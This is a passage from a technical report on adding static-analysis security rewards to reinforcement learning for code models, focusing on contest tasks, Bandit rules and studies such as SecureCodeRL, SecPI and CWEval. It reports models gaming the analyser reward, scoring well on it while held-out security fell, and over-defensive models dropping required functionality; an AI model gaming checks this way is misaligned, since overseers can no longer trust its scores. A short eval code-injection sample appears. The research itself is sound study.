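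A contest program's only possible source is its standard input. The table below lists its sinks and assets and shows whether functional tests already penalize each fault.

| Weakness class | Does the needed sink or asset exist? | Do functional tests punish the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | No, there is no database | No |
| Shell injection (CWE-78) | Only if the program runs a system command, which the problem never requires | No, unless the sandbox blocks the command |
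| HTML injection (CWE-79) | No, a script reads the output instead of a browser | No, and escaping the output can make a correct answer fail |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | No, the problem involves no files | No |
| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | No, the input is plain text, so there are no stored objects to load | No |
| Missing authorisation (CWE-862) | No, there are no accounts or private records | No |
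| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | No, there is no secret to protect | No |
| Memory errors (such as CWE-787) | Yes in C++, where any array can be the sink | Only if a legal input causes a crash or a wrong answer |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | Yes in C++, but not for Python's ordinary integers | Usually, if a test uses large enough numbers |
| Resource exhaustion (CWE-400) | Yes, in any language | Yes, if a legal test exceeds the time or memory limit |

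In the first seven rows, the functional tests don't penalize the fault because it is normally absent. The usual defense against HTML injection can even be harmful here. To display the text `a<b`, a web page should write the "less than" sign as `&lt;` so that a browser doesn't mistake it for the start of a tag. But a contest program that prints `a&lt;b` where the judge expects `a<b` gets a reward of 0.

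Integer overflow usually produces an ordinary wrong answer. A 32-bit signed integer can hold values only up to 2,147,483,647, so a C++ program that adds three numbers of 1,000,000,000 each in such a variable will typically print −1,294,967,296. One valid test with large numbers is enough to reveal the mistake. In other software, overflow can become a security problem, for example when the program uses the wrong number to decide how much memory to reserve.

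Sijwali and Saha recorded how programs failed on APPS+ problems before they trained their own model. About 8% of the failures were timeouts, 5% were crashes and 2% were memory errors. Most of the rest were wrong or missing output. Functional tests therefore already penalise some faults, such as timeouts and crashes, that would also matter in a public service.

### Memory errors and worst-case inputs

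Memory errors are the best reason to think that contest programs may be suitable for security training. They can be among the most damaging weaknesses in C and C++, and they can occur in programs that use no database or web server. They can also occur on inputs that satisfy the problem's guarantees, so those guarantees don't always excuse them.

Suppose a contestant declares the same array of 100,000 integers but stores the numbers in positions 1 to n instead of 0 to n − 1. The program is incorrect because n = 100,000 is a legal input, and the last number then goes past the end of the array. ICPC lists an out-of-range subscript as a possible cause of a runtime error, but the judge reports that error only if the program crashes. The extra integer may land in unused memory, and the program may still print the right answer and get the full reward.

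The verifier could get more information from AddressSanitizer, a tool built into common C++ compilers that adds instructions to stop a program when it accesses memory outside an array. If the verifier compiled each rollout with it and ran only the existing tests, the program with shifted positions would fail, and the earlier program with an array of exactly the right size would correctly pass. The check would also stay within the guarantees in the problem statement.

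A memory check would help only with C or C++ rollouts, and many of the open training sets described earlier focus on Python, which raises an exception when a program reads past the end of a list. The check would be better suited to SYNTHETIC-1's C++ translations, but it would still catch only errors that some legal test triggers.

Resource exhaustion raises a different objection, because contest inputs can be designed to cause it. Some tests in CodeContests+ are designed to trigger likely mistakes. In interactive problems, ICPC allows the judge to adapt its input to a program's earlier output to expose errors. These inputs obey the stated limits but are still chosen to make the program fail.

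Python dictionaries are a realistic example. Python places integer keys in a dictionary by a fixed rule, so someone who knows the rule can choose keys that keep colliding. Building a dictionary from 100,000 such keys can take billions of steps instead of roughly 100,000. An attacker could use such keys to slow down a web service that stores numbers from its users in a dictionary. This weakness belongs to CWE-407, inefficient algorithmic complexity.

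If a dataset's tests include keys that collide in a hash table, a program that relies on a plain dictionary exceeds the time limit and gets no reward, while one that sorts the numbers may pass. A separate security term in the reward would help only where the tests lack such inputs, and adding them to the tests would be a more direct fix.

### The `int` and `eval` programs

Python also has sinks of its own that need no outside system, such as `eval`. Written out in full, the earlier pair of programs for finding the largest number could look like this:

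```
n = int(input())
numbers = [int(x) for x in input().split()]
print(max(numbers))
```

```
n = eval(input())
numbers = [eval(x) for x in input().split()]
print(max(numbers))
```

Both programs pass all four tests in the sample record. The second is slower because Python compiles each number as code. For 100,000 numbers this might take about half a second, well within DeepCoder's time limit.

Now suppose an attacker controls the input and sends these two lines:

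```
1
__import__('os').getcwd()
```

The first program stops with an error because the second line isn't an integer. The second program has a code injection flaw (CWE-94), so it runs the expression and prints the name of the folder it is running in. Other expressions could read or delete any file the process's permissions allow.

Unlike the oversized C++ array, the weakness of `eval` does not depend on a size limit, and the version that uses `int` is just as short and at least as fast. A security reward that favours `int` would therefore improve the code without making the task harder. The harm is hypothetical while the program runs only on a judge's tests, but `eval` is dangerous in almost any program that receives text from strangers.

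Few contest tasks give a model a reason to use such a function. The two obvious uses are converting input to numbers or lists, as above, and evaluating an arithmetic expression. If the input is `2+3*4` and the task is to print its value, `eval` computes 14 in one line of code.

The second use is harder to replace. Bandit's *blacklist_calls*, the documentation of its rules on dangerous calls, suggests `ast.literal_eval`, which safely reads numbers, lists and other fixed values but rejects `2+3*4`. A secure solution has to parse the expression itself and apply the order of operations, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Depending on the weights, the security term could favour a careful parser with a bug over a working program that uses `eval`.

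Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, describe a similar case outside contests. A program written by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B checked a mathematical expression against a list of forbidden content and then passed it to `eval`. The program passed the unit tests but failed a security test. The study covers 12 models and 899 tasks with security tests, and it presents a method for choosing the most secure of several generated programs.

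Rahman and colleagues also found that for 86% of insecure working programs, all the other programs sampled for the same task were insecure too. In a GRPO group where every rollout uses `eval`, the security term would cancel out.

### Bandit's rules on contest code

Bandit's *Test Plugins* lists 44 plugins, and the page on dangerous calls describes another 20 rules that are still active. Most concern things that a contest solution doesn't use, such as web frameworks, encrypted connections, remote logins and XML files. The table shows rules that a contest program could plausibly trigger.

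| Rule | Severity | How contest code could trigger it | Is the warning justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B307, `eval` | Medium | Converting or calculating input | Yes, if input text reaches the call |
| B102, `exec` | Medium | Running code that the program assembled as text | Yes, if the text includes input |
| B301, `pickle` | Medium | Copying a grid by saving and reloading it in memory | No, the program created the data itself |
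| B101, `assert` | Low | Checking a limit or an assumption | No |
| B311, `random` | Low | Choosing a random element in an algorithm | No, there is no secret to guess |
| B105, hard-coded password | Low | Comparing a variable called `token` with a bracket | No |
| B110, ignored exception | Low | Ignoring the error at the end of the input | No |
| B403 and B404, imports | Low | Importing `pickle` or `subprocess` | Not by itself |

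Even Bandit's `eval` rule doesn't check where the text comes from. Sijwali and Saha's example of an insecure shortcut sets a variable to the text "a + b" and passes it to `eval`. Bandit flags the call, although no input can change that text as written, so an attacker can't inject code. The `exec` rule has the same limitation. OpenStack's *bandit.plugins package*, an older copy of the documentation, lists `exec` findings as medium severity with high confidence.

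Some of the false alarms would penalise careful programming. A rollout might check its input with `assert 1 <= n <= 100000`. Bandit's *B101* flags `assert` because Python removes these checks in optimised mode, and some projects had relied on them for protection. The warning is sensible for a server, but on a contest task it gives a program with a check a lower security score than one without.

Bandit's rule on random numbers has a similar effect. It flags `random.choice` because an attacker might predict its results when a program uses them for passwords or keys. Quicksort is very slow if it keeps choosing an unlucky element to divide the list, and an adversarial test can force this when the choice is predictable. Choosing the element at random prevents this. A program that first shuffles the list with `random.shuffle`, which the rule doesn't list, and then always takes the first element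 gets the same protection without a finding.

The results also depend on the Bandit version. The call list for Bandit 1.7.8 lacks `random.sample` and `random.getrandbits`, which the newer list includes, so an update could change a rollout's reward even if the program stays the same. Bandit also removed its check for `input`. In Python 2, `input` evaluated whatever it read, so a program that began with `n = input()` had the same weakness as the `eval` version above. In Python 3, it returns plain text instead.

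Bandit's password rule, *B105*, can flag solutions to the expression task. Programs that parse expressions often split the text into tokens and contain lines such as `if token == "("`. *B105* treats "token" as a possible name for a password, and the rule can be noisy, according to its documentation. A parser that avoids `eval` may therefore still get a finding, although a less severe one than `eval` would.

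Programs that read until the input runs out often catch the resulting error and ignore it. According to OpenStack's *B110*, ignored errors are a potential security issue because an unusual number of them may indicate an attack on a service, but a contest program has no operator watching its errors. Bandit flags `except: pass` by default, but it flags `except EOFError: pass`, which names the expected error, only if the user turns on an option. Bandit's *blacklist_imports* also flags any program that imports `pickle` or `subprocess`.

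Counting only findings of medium severity or higher, as Liu and colleagues did with CodeGuru, would remove most of these false alarms. On contest code, the remaining findings would mainly be uses of `eval`, `exec` and occasionally `pickle`. The reward would be less noisy, but it would rarely differ between rollouts. Sijwali and Saha's small evaluation had no Bandit findings.

Analysers also have trouble with richer tasks. Rahman and colleagues found that analysers reported a matching weakness in only 15% of the insecure working programs and 12% of the secure ones. The usual flaw was a missing check, which often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. On contest tasks, many missing checks are not flaws, so a tool that looks for them would need information about what the problem guarantees.

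### Habits that carry over

A model trained on contest tasks will also write other software. Even if `eval` does no harm in a contest, discouraging it there might make the model less likely to use it in web server code. This is a good argument for a security reward on contest tasks, and there is evidence that secure coding can carry over from one kind of task to another.

In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason about security without being told to. They started with a tenth of KodCode and used GPT-4o-mini to select 1,327 tasks whose solutions might contain a weakness. A stronger model then wrote solutions to these tasks, first listing the CWE types that might apply and considering how to avoid them. The models being trained learned to imitate its reasoning and code.

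After training on Python tasks alone, four models gave correct and secure answers to problems in other languages 4.5 to 14.0 percentage points more often. QwQ-32B also improved on memory-safety problems after training only on injection weaknesses, and vice versa. The security gains sometimes came with worse performance on LiveCodeBench, where changes ranged from a 6.8% drop to a 2% improvement.

These results support the idea that security habits can spread, but the training differed from a security reward on contest tasks. Every training example came from a task selected for its possible weaknesses and included explicit reasoning about them. A Bandit score shows only that one program had a finding and another did not. It might teach a model to avoid `eval` everywhere, but there is less reason to expect it to teach the model to check file paths or permissions. Habits learned from false alarms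 could also spread, so a model that learned to avoid `assert` in contests might leave out useful checks elsewhere.

Suitable tasks also appear to be rare in a general coding dataset. If a tenth of KodCode is about 45,000 problems, the filter kept roughly 3% of them. The share could differ among pure contest problems.

Contest training might also teach a model bad habits, since it rewards programs that trust their input completely, although it doesn't penalise harmless checks. It is an open question whether a model that practises on thousands of contest problems becomes less careful with real users' data. Answering it would require testing the same model on security tasks before and after contest training.

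Whether a program is insecure seems to depend more on the task than on the model that wrote it. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the task accounted for 57% of the variance in whether a working program was insecure, and the model accounted for only 6%. All their tasks had security tests, so even among problems chosen for security, some led to insecure code much more often than others.

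## What happened when security training used competitive-programming tasks

SecureCodeRL (Sijwali and Saha) appears to be the only published trial that rewarded a model for passing a security check on contest problems. The check, Bandit, found no issues in any program from the final evaluation, but it could not parse most of them. The result fits the argument that such programs have almost no attack surface, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

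### SecureCodeRL's programs before and after training

Before training their own model, Sijwali and Saha measured how three open models did on standard-input problems from APPS+:

| Model | Valid Python | Passed every test | No security finding | Flagged share of valid programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 83.4% | 14.3% | 96.3% | 4.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 48.9% | 7.6% | 99.5% | 1.0% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 20.2% | 1.3% | 99.7% | 1.5% |

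(The last column follows from the others if every flagged program was valid Python.)

StarCoder2 looks the most secure of the three, but four-fifths of its programs were not valid Python. According to PyCQA, which maintains Bandit, the tool uses Python's own parser and so accepts only code that is valid for the installed Python version. Bandit lists a file it can't parse as skipped and reports no issues in it. A reward that only counts findings therefore gives a broken program the highest security score. Sijwali and Saha describe no separate rule for such programs.

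For the trial itself they used a smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct. They first trained it on example solutions and then ran PPO with the reward described earlier, 0.6 times a functional score plus 0.4 times a Bandit-based security score. About a quarter of the failures in their benchmark had printed nothing at all, and a pass-or-fail reward can't distinguish a forgotten print statement from a syntax error. They therefore gave partial credit in stages:

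| What the program does | Functional score | Total reward with no finding |
|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 | 0.40 |
| Parses | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Prints something | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T | up to 1.00 |

They evaluated four versions of the model on 20 prompts each. "PPO-continue" resumed training from the "PPO-simple" version.

| Version | Valid Python | Passed at least one test | No Bandit finding | Mean reward |
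|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example solutions only | 9 of 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.40 |
| PPO-simple | 3 of 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.40 |
| PPO-fresh | 5 of 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.40 |
| PPO-continue | 12 of 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.41 |

The security score was 1.0 for all 80 programs, so it added the same 0.4 to every reward and accounted for nearly the whole average. PPO-simple earned a mean of 0.40 although 17 of its 20 programs were not even valid Python. (The averages in the table can't include the staged credit. Nine valid programs out of 20 would by themselves have lifted the first average to at least 0.45. The figures fit a functional score equal to the plain share of tests passed.)

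Bandit flagged none of the 80 programs, but this is weak evidence that contest code rarely triggers it, because only 29 of them were valid Python. If each of those 29 had a 4.4% chance of being flagged, the rate for the larger DeepSeek model, there would still be about a 27% chance that none were flagged. Sijwali and Saha also kept a rough count of suspicious text patterns, which rose in PPO-continue. They attribute the rise to longer and more varied programs and treat Bandit's results as the reference.

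The paper describes the trial as a pilot that still needs at least a few hundred prompts and a comparison of training with and without the security term. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the term changed the model. Bandit may have flagged some programs during training, but the paper gives no count.

### What one finding does to a group

SecureCodeRL used PPO, but GRPO's group formula can be applied to the same reward. In the earlier example, where three of eight rollouts passed, the advantage without findings was +1.29 for passing rollouts and −0.77 for failing ones. One finding reduced a passing program's advantage to +0.10.

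The designer wanted this penalty for programs that pass their input to `eval`. But a false alarm, such as a warning about `random.choice` in a sorting routine, removes 92% of the reinforcement for a correct and harmless program. After enough false alarms of the same type, the model learns to avoid a harmless construct that may have made the program faster.

The staged functional score makes this worse because it also gives credit to programs that print wrong answers. In the table, one of the three correct programs has a finding, and the five incorrect programs print something but pass no tests.

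| Rollouts | Reward, binary functional score | Advantage | Reward, staged functional score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct programs, clean | 1.00 | +1.68 | 1.00 | +1.58 |
| One correct program, flagged | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.60 | −1.58 |
| Five wrong programs, clean | 0.40 | −0.69 | 0.76 | −0.32 |

With the staged score, training would discourage the flagged correct program far more strongly than the wrong ones. SecureCodeRL maps findings to a score between 0 and 1, so a minor finding may reduce the reward less than this example assumes. But a correct program gets a higher reward than a program that has no findings and prints nonsense only if the correct program's security score is above 0.4.

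A finding has no effect when every correct program has one. If Bandit flags all three passing programs in the group with the binary score, they get a reward of 0.6, the failing programs get 0.4, and the advantages return to +1.29 and −0.77. On a task where every correct rollout calls `eval`, the model learns nothing from even a justified finding, because the group contains no correct program without one.

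On the benchmark, 3.7% of DeepSeek's programs had findings. As a rough estimate, if findings were independent, about 26% of groups of eight would contain at least one program with a finding (1 − 0.963⁸). At StarCoder2's rate of 0.3%, about 2.4% of groups would.

Findings are probably not independent, though, since some tasks tend to lead to a flagged construct and most don't. Suppose the overall rate is still 3.7%, but all findings come from 7.4% of tasks, and each rollout on those tasks has a 50% chance of one. Then only about 7.4% of groups contain a finding. In the extreme case, 3.7% of tasks produce a finding in every rollout, and the security term changes no advantages. Rahman and colleagues' data, described earlier, suggest that strong clustering is realistic, at least on security tasks.

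Sijwali and Saha do not report which rules their benchmark programs triggered, so the share of false alarms is unknown. Even on tasks chosen for security, analysers' results often differ from human reviewers' judgments. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), human reviewers checked each generated program for one target weakness and labelled it secure or vulnerable. Semgrep's results matched the human labels on 65% of the programs and CodeQL's on 61%. The reviewers labelled 61% of the programs secure, so a tool that approved every program would have matched their labels as often as CodeQL did.

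### The same kind of reward on other tasks

Other teams combined tests with program analysis but took their security tasks from elsewhere. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses as its reward a weighted average of the share of tests passed and a quality score, which is 1 if the analysis finds no defect and 0 otherwise. A program that doesn't run gets −1, so broken code gets no credit for passing the analysis.

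Yao and colleagues trained separate models on three sets of tasks. SafeSQL asks for database queries built from user input, and SecCodePLT+ covers a wider range of security-sensitive tasks. For both, the team built a detector that looks for paths from untrusted input to a dangerous operation. The third set, APPS+, is their own selection of APPS problems and differs from another dataset of the same name. For this set, they based the quality score on MyPy, a tool that finds missing type annotations and mismatched types in Python, and did not check for security weaknesses.

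The results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model were:

| Tasks | Reward | Passed all tests | No defect found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL | Before training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| | Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| | Tests and analysis | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |
| SecCodePLT+ | Before training | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% |
| | Tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| | Tests and analysis | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |
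| APPS+ | Before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| | Tests and analysis | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Contest problems can evidently support a second reward term, since the type checker found a defect in most programs before training and the model could remove these defects without passing fewer tests. Programs written for the same problems have far fewer security defects to correct.

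The SafeSQL results are more worrying. Training with tests alone made the model much better at writing queries that return the right rows, but the share of its programs without a detected weakness fell from 88% to 6%. The two smaller models showed the same pattern, with falls from 54% to 5% and from 46% to 8%. A query that pastes user input straight into its text passes the tests as easily as a safe one, and training seems to have converged on the unsafe form. So where a task has a real attack surface, a functional reward can make insecure code much more common, rather than merely failing to reduce it.

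The same analysis supplied the quality reward and produced the "no defect found" column, so a model could improve this figure by learning what the detector misses. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested this on SecCodePLT+ in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* and graded the trained models with the dataset's own functional and safety tests. They ran GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt, weighted the functional and security scores equally, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

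They compared Yao's static analysis with a trained scoring model called SecCodePRM and with their own method, FALCON. Before training begins, FALCON has a language model write attack scripts for each task. During training, a sandbox runs these scripts against each rollout's program, and fixed rules look for signs that an attack worked. These were the shares of held-out programs that were both correct and secure:

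| Security reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |

Every model's training reward rose steadily. With the smaller model, the static-analysis reward kept rising while performance on the held-out tests began to fall, because the model was learning to satisfy the analyser without writing safer programs. Le and colleagues found that adding FALCON to either of the other rewards improved results, to 70.9% and 77.3% with the larger model.

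FALCON gives the full security score unless it observes a successful attack, even when the evidence is unclear. Le and colleagues chose this rule because repeated false alarms would penalise correct code and push the model towards over-defensive programs that do less. As a result, a weakness is not penalised if none of the prepared attacks reaches it.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* uses 24,000 newly generated prompts in five programming languages instead of contest problems. The researchers started from known vulnerable code, had a language model describe projects where that code might occur, and asked for tasks likely to lead to the same weakness.

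### How CWEval measures secure code

Comparing sources of training tasks requires a test that is independent of all of them. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 119 small programming tasks in Python, JavaScript, Go, C and C++. The tasks cover 31 CWE types, and each has functional tests and security tests. For example, one task asks for a function that returns a welcome message containing a user's name for display on a web page. A functional test supplies an ordinary name and checks the message. A security test could supply a name that contains a script and check that the function makes the script harmless.

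Each task also comes with at least two reference programs. A secure one passes all the tests, and an insecure one passes the functional tests but fails a security test. These programs prove that a working solution to the task can contain a vulnerability but doesn't have to. The prompts don't mention security. Peng and colleagues note that most tasks in ordinary coding benchmarks involve no security-critical operation, so those benchmarks can almost never elicit vulnerable code.

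*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) explains that a program fails the security tests only if it behaves insecurely on the attack input, regardless of how its code looks. Peng and colleagues use AddressSanitizer to detect memory errors in C programs and a time limit to detect weaknesses that let an attacker overload a service.

CWEval reports two measures. func@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts passes the functional tests, and func-sec@k estimates the chance that at least one passes both kinds. With n attempts at a task, of which c pass both, the second is

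```
func-sec@k = average over tasks of  1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the share of attempts that pass everything. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 80.8% on func@1 and 50.2% on func-sec@1, so about 62% of its working programs were secure.

Measuring functionality and security on the same tasks can reveal damage that separate benchmarks miss. SafeCoder, an earlier method of supervised security training, had appeared to make a CodeLlama model more secure without reducing its functionality, but that evaluation measured functionality on conventional coding tasks and security on others. On CWEval, SafeCoder training lowered the model's func@1 from 30.8% to 15.4% and its func-sec@1 from 13.8% to 7.4%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model learned to avoid security-sensitive operations altogether.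 An algorithmic benchmark would not reveal this, because its tasks rarely require such operations.

Researchers can also use the benchmark to check analysers against observed behaviour. Le and colleagues found that CodeQL flagged only 33.6% of the insecure cases in programs written for CWEval, and 18.0% of the secure ones. A reward based on those verdicts would miss about two-thirds of the insecure cases and penalise nearly a fifth of the secure ones.

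### Contest problems compared with practical tasks

The clearest evidence about contest problems as material for security training comes from SecPI, the supervised method introduced earlier. Wang and colleagues had used a language model to select 1,327 KodCode problems for it. This classifier named 1,888 possible weaknesses in them, most often these:

| Weakness | Times named | Could a contest program have it? |
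|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled recursion (CWE-674) | 210 | Yes, though a large test may make the program crash |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 201 | No, contest tasks involve no files |
| Error messages that reveal information (CWE-209) | 133 | No, the program has no secrets |
| Predictable random numbers (CWE-338) | 126 | No, there is nothing for an attacker to guess |
| Excessive memory allocation (CWE-789) | 107 | Yes, though a memory limit may catch it |

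Of the selected problems, 136 came from KodCode's APPS part, so the filter kept some problems with a contest background. Some details of the selection are uncertain because the paper's main text gives GPT-4o-mini as the classifier and 78 as the number of CWE types, while the appendix gives o3-mini and 100.

The teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, followed instructions to look for weaknesses. The model in training received the problem without those instructions and learned to imitate the teacher's answer.

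To find out how much the choice of tasks mattered, Wang and colleagues repeated the process with two other sets of the same size. One came from the KodCode problems that the classifier had judged irrelevant to security. The other consisted of contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They trained QwQ-32B on each set and tested it on CWEval, with changes from the untrained model in brackets:

| Training tasks | Correct and secure | Secure share of correct programs | Correct | Correct but insecure |
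|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 57.5% | 84% | 36% |
| LiveCodeBench contest problems | 45.9% (−2.3) | 65.0% (+7.5) | 71% | 25% |
| KodCode, not security-relevant | 55.8% (+7.6) | 83.4% (+25.9) | 67% | 11% |
| KodCode, security-relevant | 62.2% (+14.0) | 87.5% (+30.0) | 71% | 9% |

The last two columns follow from dividing the first measure by the second. (The table for this comparison in the paper prints 63.2% in the last row, but the paper's main results give 62.2%, which also matches the stated gain of 14.0 points.)

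After training on contest problems, the model wrote fewer insecure programs but also fewer working ones, and the share that were both correct and secure fell by 2.3 points. Wang and colleagues sampled five programs for each of 118 tasks, so this drop is about 14 of 590 programs and could be chance. Training on security-relevant tasks raised the share by 14.0 points, or about 83 programs.

All three trained versions solved fewer CWEval tasks than the original model. The version trained on contest problems and the one trained on security-relevant tasks each wrote correct programs about 71% of the time. The 16-point gap between them in programs that were both correct and secure therefore comes from a difference in security, not correctness.

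In the third row, the KodCode problems outside the security selection produced more than half of the gain in correct and secure programs and most of the gain in the secure share. Even the contest problems raised the secure share by 7.5 points. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the attack-surface argument, in which tasks with nothing to attack teach nothing about security.

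One possible reason is that some of these problems did have an attack surface. Under the filter's instructions, the classifier had to be very conservative and count weaknesses that depend on user input only when the task clearly processed such input. The "not security-relevant" set might well have included a function that opens a file whose name is passed as an argument.

The training method probably matters more. In SecPI, the teacher considers possible weaknesses on every problem, and the student learns from that reasoning even when the final program has nothing to protect. In another experiment that supports this, Wang and colleagues told the teacher which CWE types applied to each task. Training on its answers then worked much worse, apparently because the teacher no longer had to search for the weaknesses. A Bandit-based reward depends only on the finished program, so it passes on none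 of this reasoning.

The attack-surface argument therefore holds for rewards that compare finished programs, but is too strong as a claim about everything a model can learn from a task. It also doesn't explain why contest problems did so much worse than the other non-security tasks, since the teacher received the same instructions for both. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that security reasoning about a self-contained contest problem is occasional and probably imaginary, because the problem has no real weakness to find. The practical KodCode tasks use libraries and resemble ordinary software, so the teacher has something real to analyse even if no weakness applies. The researchers recommend practical problems with external dependencies, whether or not they are relevant to security.

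The study did not check how often the teacher's warnings about contest problems were imaginary, and its comparison covers one model. The two sources also differ in ways other than their dependencies, such as difficulty and task wording. No one seems to have repeated the comparison with reinforcement learning, using the same security reward on contest problems and on practical tasks.

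## Choosing tasks on which a security check can act

Someone who wants a security reward can look for suitable tasks in four steps, each of which takes more work than the last. They can measure whether the check can act on tasks in their existing dataset, filter that dataset for better tasks, write new prompts, or add security tests to repository tasks. It makes sense to stop at the first step that works.

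### Measure how often verdicts differ

A security term affects training only when rollouts of the same task get different verdicts. To measure how often this happens, a trainer can generate eight rollouts for each of a few hundred tasks with the untrained model and run the check on those that pass the functional tests. Leaving out the failures matters because an analyser reports no vulnerabilities in a program it can't parse.

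Here is an invented result for three tasks on which all eight rollouts work:

| Task | Rollouts with a finding | Effect of the security term |
|---|---|---|
| Return the largest number | 0 of 8 | None |
| Calculate the value of an expression | 8 of 8 | None |
| Return a stored report by name | 3 of 8 | Favours the five clean programs |

The check flagged 11 of the 24 programs, or 46%, but only one task in three can teach the model anything about security. The overall rate of findings is therefore the wrong number to look at. If each rollout of a task has a chance p of a finding, and the rollouts are independent, the chance that a group of n contains both verdicts is

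```
1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

For groups of eight, this is 8% when p is 0.01, 34% when it is 0.05 and 83% when it is 0.2.

Rollouts use more resources than the security checks. Code analysers start slowly, but Liu and colleagues packed many programs into each CodeGuru request while training PurpCode and could check thousands in less than a minute. Throughout training, they also measured the share of prompts whose rollouts received different rewards, and used it to decide how many prompts to draw next. If the share was 40% in one batch and the next update needed 100 such prompts, the trainer would draw 100 / 0.4 = 250. At 5% it would need 2,000 prompts, or 16,000 rollouts in groups of eight. Anyone who copies this method should count differences in the security term separately, since rewards can differ because of test results even when the security verdicts never vary.

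Some security tasks already have public rollouts. *CWE-bench* (2026) includes 100 public tasks in which an agent audits a repository, and 4,400 rollouts with rewards, four per task from each of eleven agents.

An analyser that misses weaknesses can produce a low rate of disagreement even on tasks that have an attack surface. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep and Bandit on programs for SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks with functional and security tests. The two analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that passed the functional tests but failed a security test. Reviewing a few dozen unflagged programs by hand, or attacking them, would reveal the missed weaknesses.

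A high rate of findings can also mislead. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026), which tests analysers on C and C++ code, found that Semgrep flagged 46.5% of vulnerable cases and 47.9% of fixed ones. Almost two thirds of the findings that counted came from one generic rule that fired equally on both. If rollouts triggered findings independently at such a rate, about 99% of groups of eight would contain both verdicts, which would look ideal, but the reward would barely distinguish vulnerable code from fixed code. Before trusting a high rate, someone has to read a sample of the findings and decide how many are justified.

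### Filter an existing dataset

Even if security findings rarely differ across the whole dataset, they may differ on some tasks. Selecting those tasks keeps their functional tests, so the reward can still check whether the code works.

One way to filter tasks is to search their stored solutions for sinks, such as calls that open files, run commands or query databases. A task is more promising if every working solution needs some form of the sink and the data that reaches it comes from the function's arguments. Finding a sink in one solution isn't enough, because the problem may not require it. For example, a contest solution may use `pickle` to copy a grid, but most other solutions won't. SecPI's filter used a language model to make a similar judgment.

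Another way is to select tasks with a static analyser. RiskyPy, one of the benchmarks that Lunghi and colleagues used, contains 73 Python tasks covering 18 CWE types. Its developers kept a task only if a small model could solve it and Bandit or Semgrep flagged a stronger model's solution. This ensures that every task has at least one solution that an analyser flags. It also excludes every weakness for which neither analyser has a rule, and it can admit tasks because of false positives.

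In BaxBench, a benchmark of web-server programs, a security alert can contradict the task. The specification requires the server to listen on 0.0.0.0, which makes it reachable from outside its container, but a Semgrep rule warns against doing so. Lunghi and colleagues showed models such alerts while the models were writing code and told them to put the task first. The models still removed the required address in 79 of 83 cases. The functional tests then failed, and so did the attacks, because nothing could reach the server. Judged only by the rate of successful attacks, the code would seem to have become safer.

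Filtering takes little effort, but it may leave too few tasks to train on. If the filter selects tasks that trigger the analyser's rules rather than tasks that expose real weaknesses, the analyser's findings will fall during training while results on independent security tests hardly improve. Lunghi and colleagues saw this pattern on RiskyPy without training any model. Methods that gave the models feedback from an analyser significantly raised the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but a separate judge, which the team had validated against human labels, confirmed a significant security gain in only two.

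### Write new prompts

A designer can create almost any number of new prompts, covering whichever weaknesses they choose. These prompts usually come without tests, so the designer needs another way to check whether a secure program does what the prompt asks.

PurpCode's security prompts started as vulnerable code. Liu and colleagues collected snippets from three kinds of source and kept those in which CodeGuru confirmed a weakness:

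| Source | Collected | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| A database of vulnerabilities in open-source projects | 8,005 | 1,934 (24.2%) |
| Existing security datasets, many translated into Python | 64,685 | 2,869 (4.4%) |
| Code that a model wrote to break particular rules | 19,284 | 2,485 (12.9%) |

They then showed each confirmed snippet to DeepSeek-R1, with an explanation of the rule it broke, and asked for prompts likely to produce similar code. About 26,000 prompts request a program. Some describe only what the program should do, such as running a shell command, while others also require an insecure method, such as Python's `os.system`. About 21,000 more supply harmless code whose natural continuation is risky, for example code that builds a file path. A similar number ask for changes to code that is already vulnerable.

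After adding disguised variants and removing easy prompts, the team had 78,000 security prompts for reinforcement learning. The CodeGuru analyser checked the answers to these, and tests checked the answers to 46,000 ordinary coding tasks from KodCode, so no answer had to satisfy both. A smaller set of prompts covered general security questions and requests for help with attacks.

For the security prompts, the team used the revised reward described earlier, which stops models from passing the analyser's check with empty answers. Secure code scores 1, a refusal without code 0.8 and vulnerable code 0.

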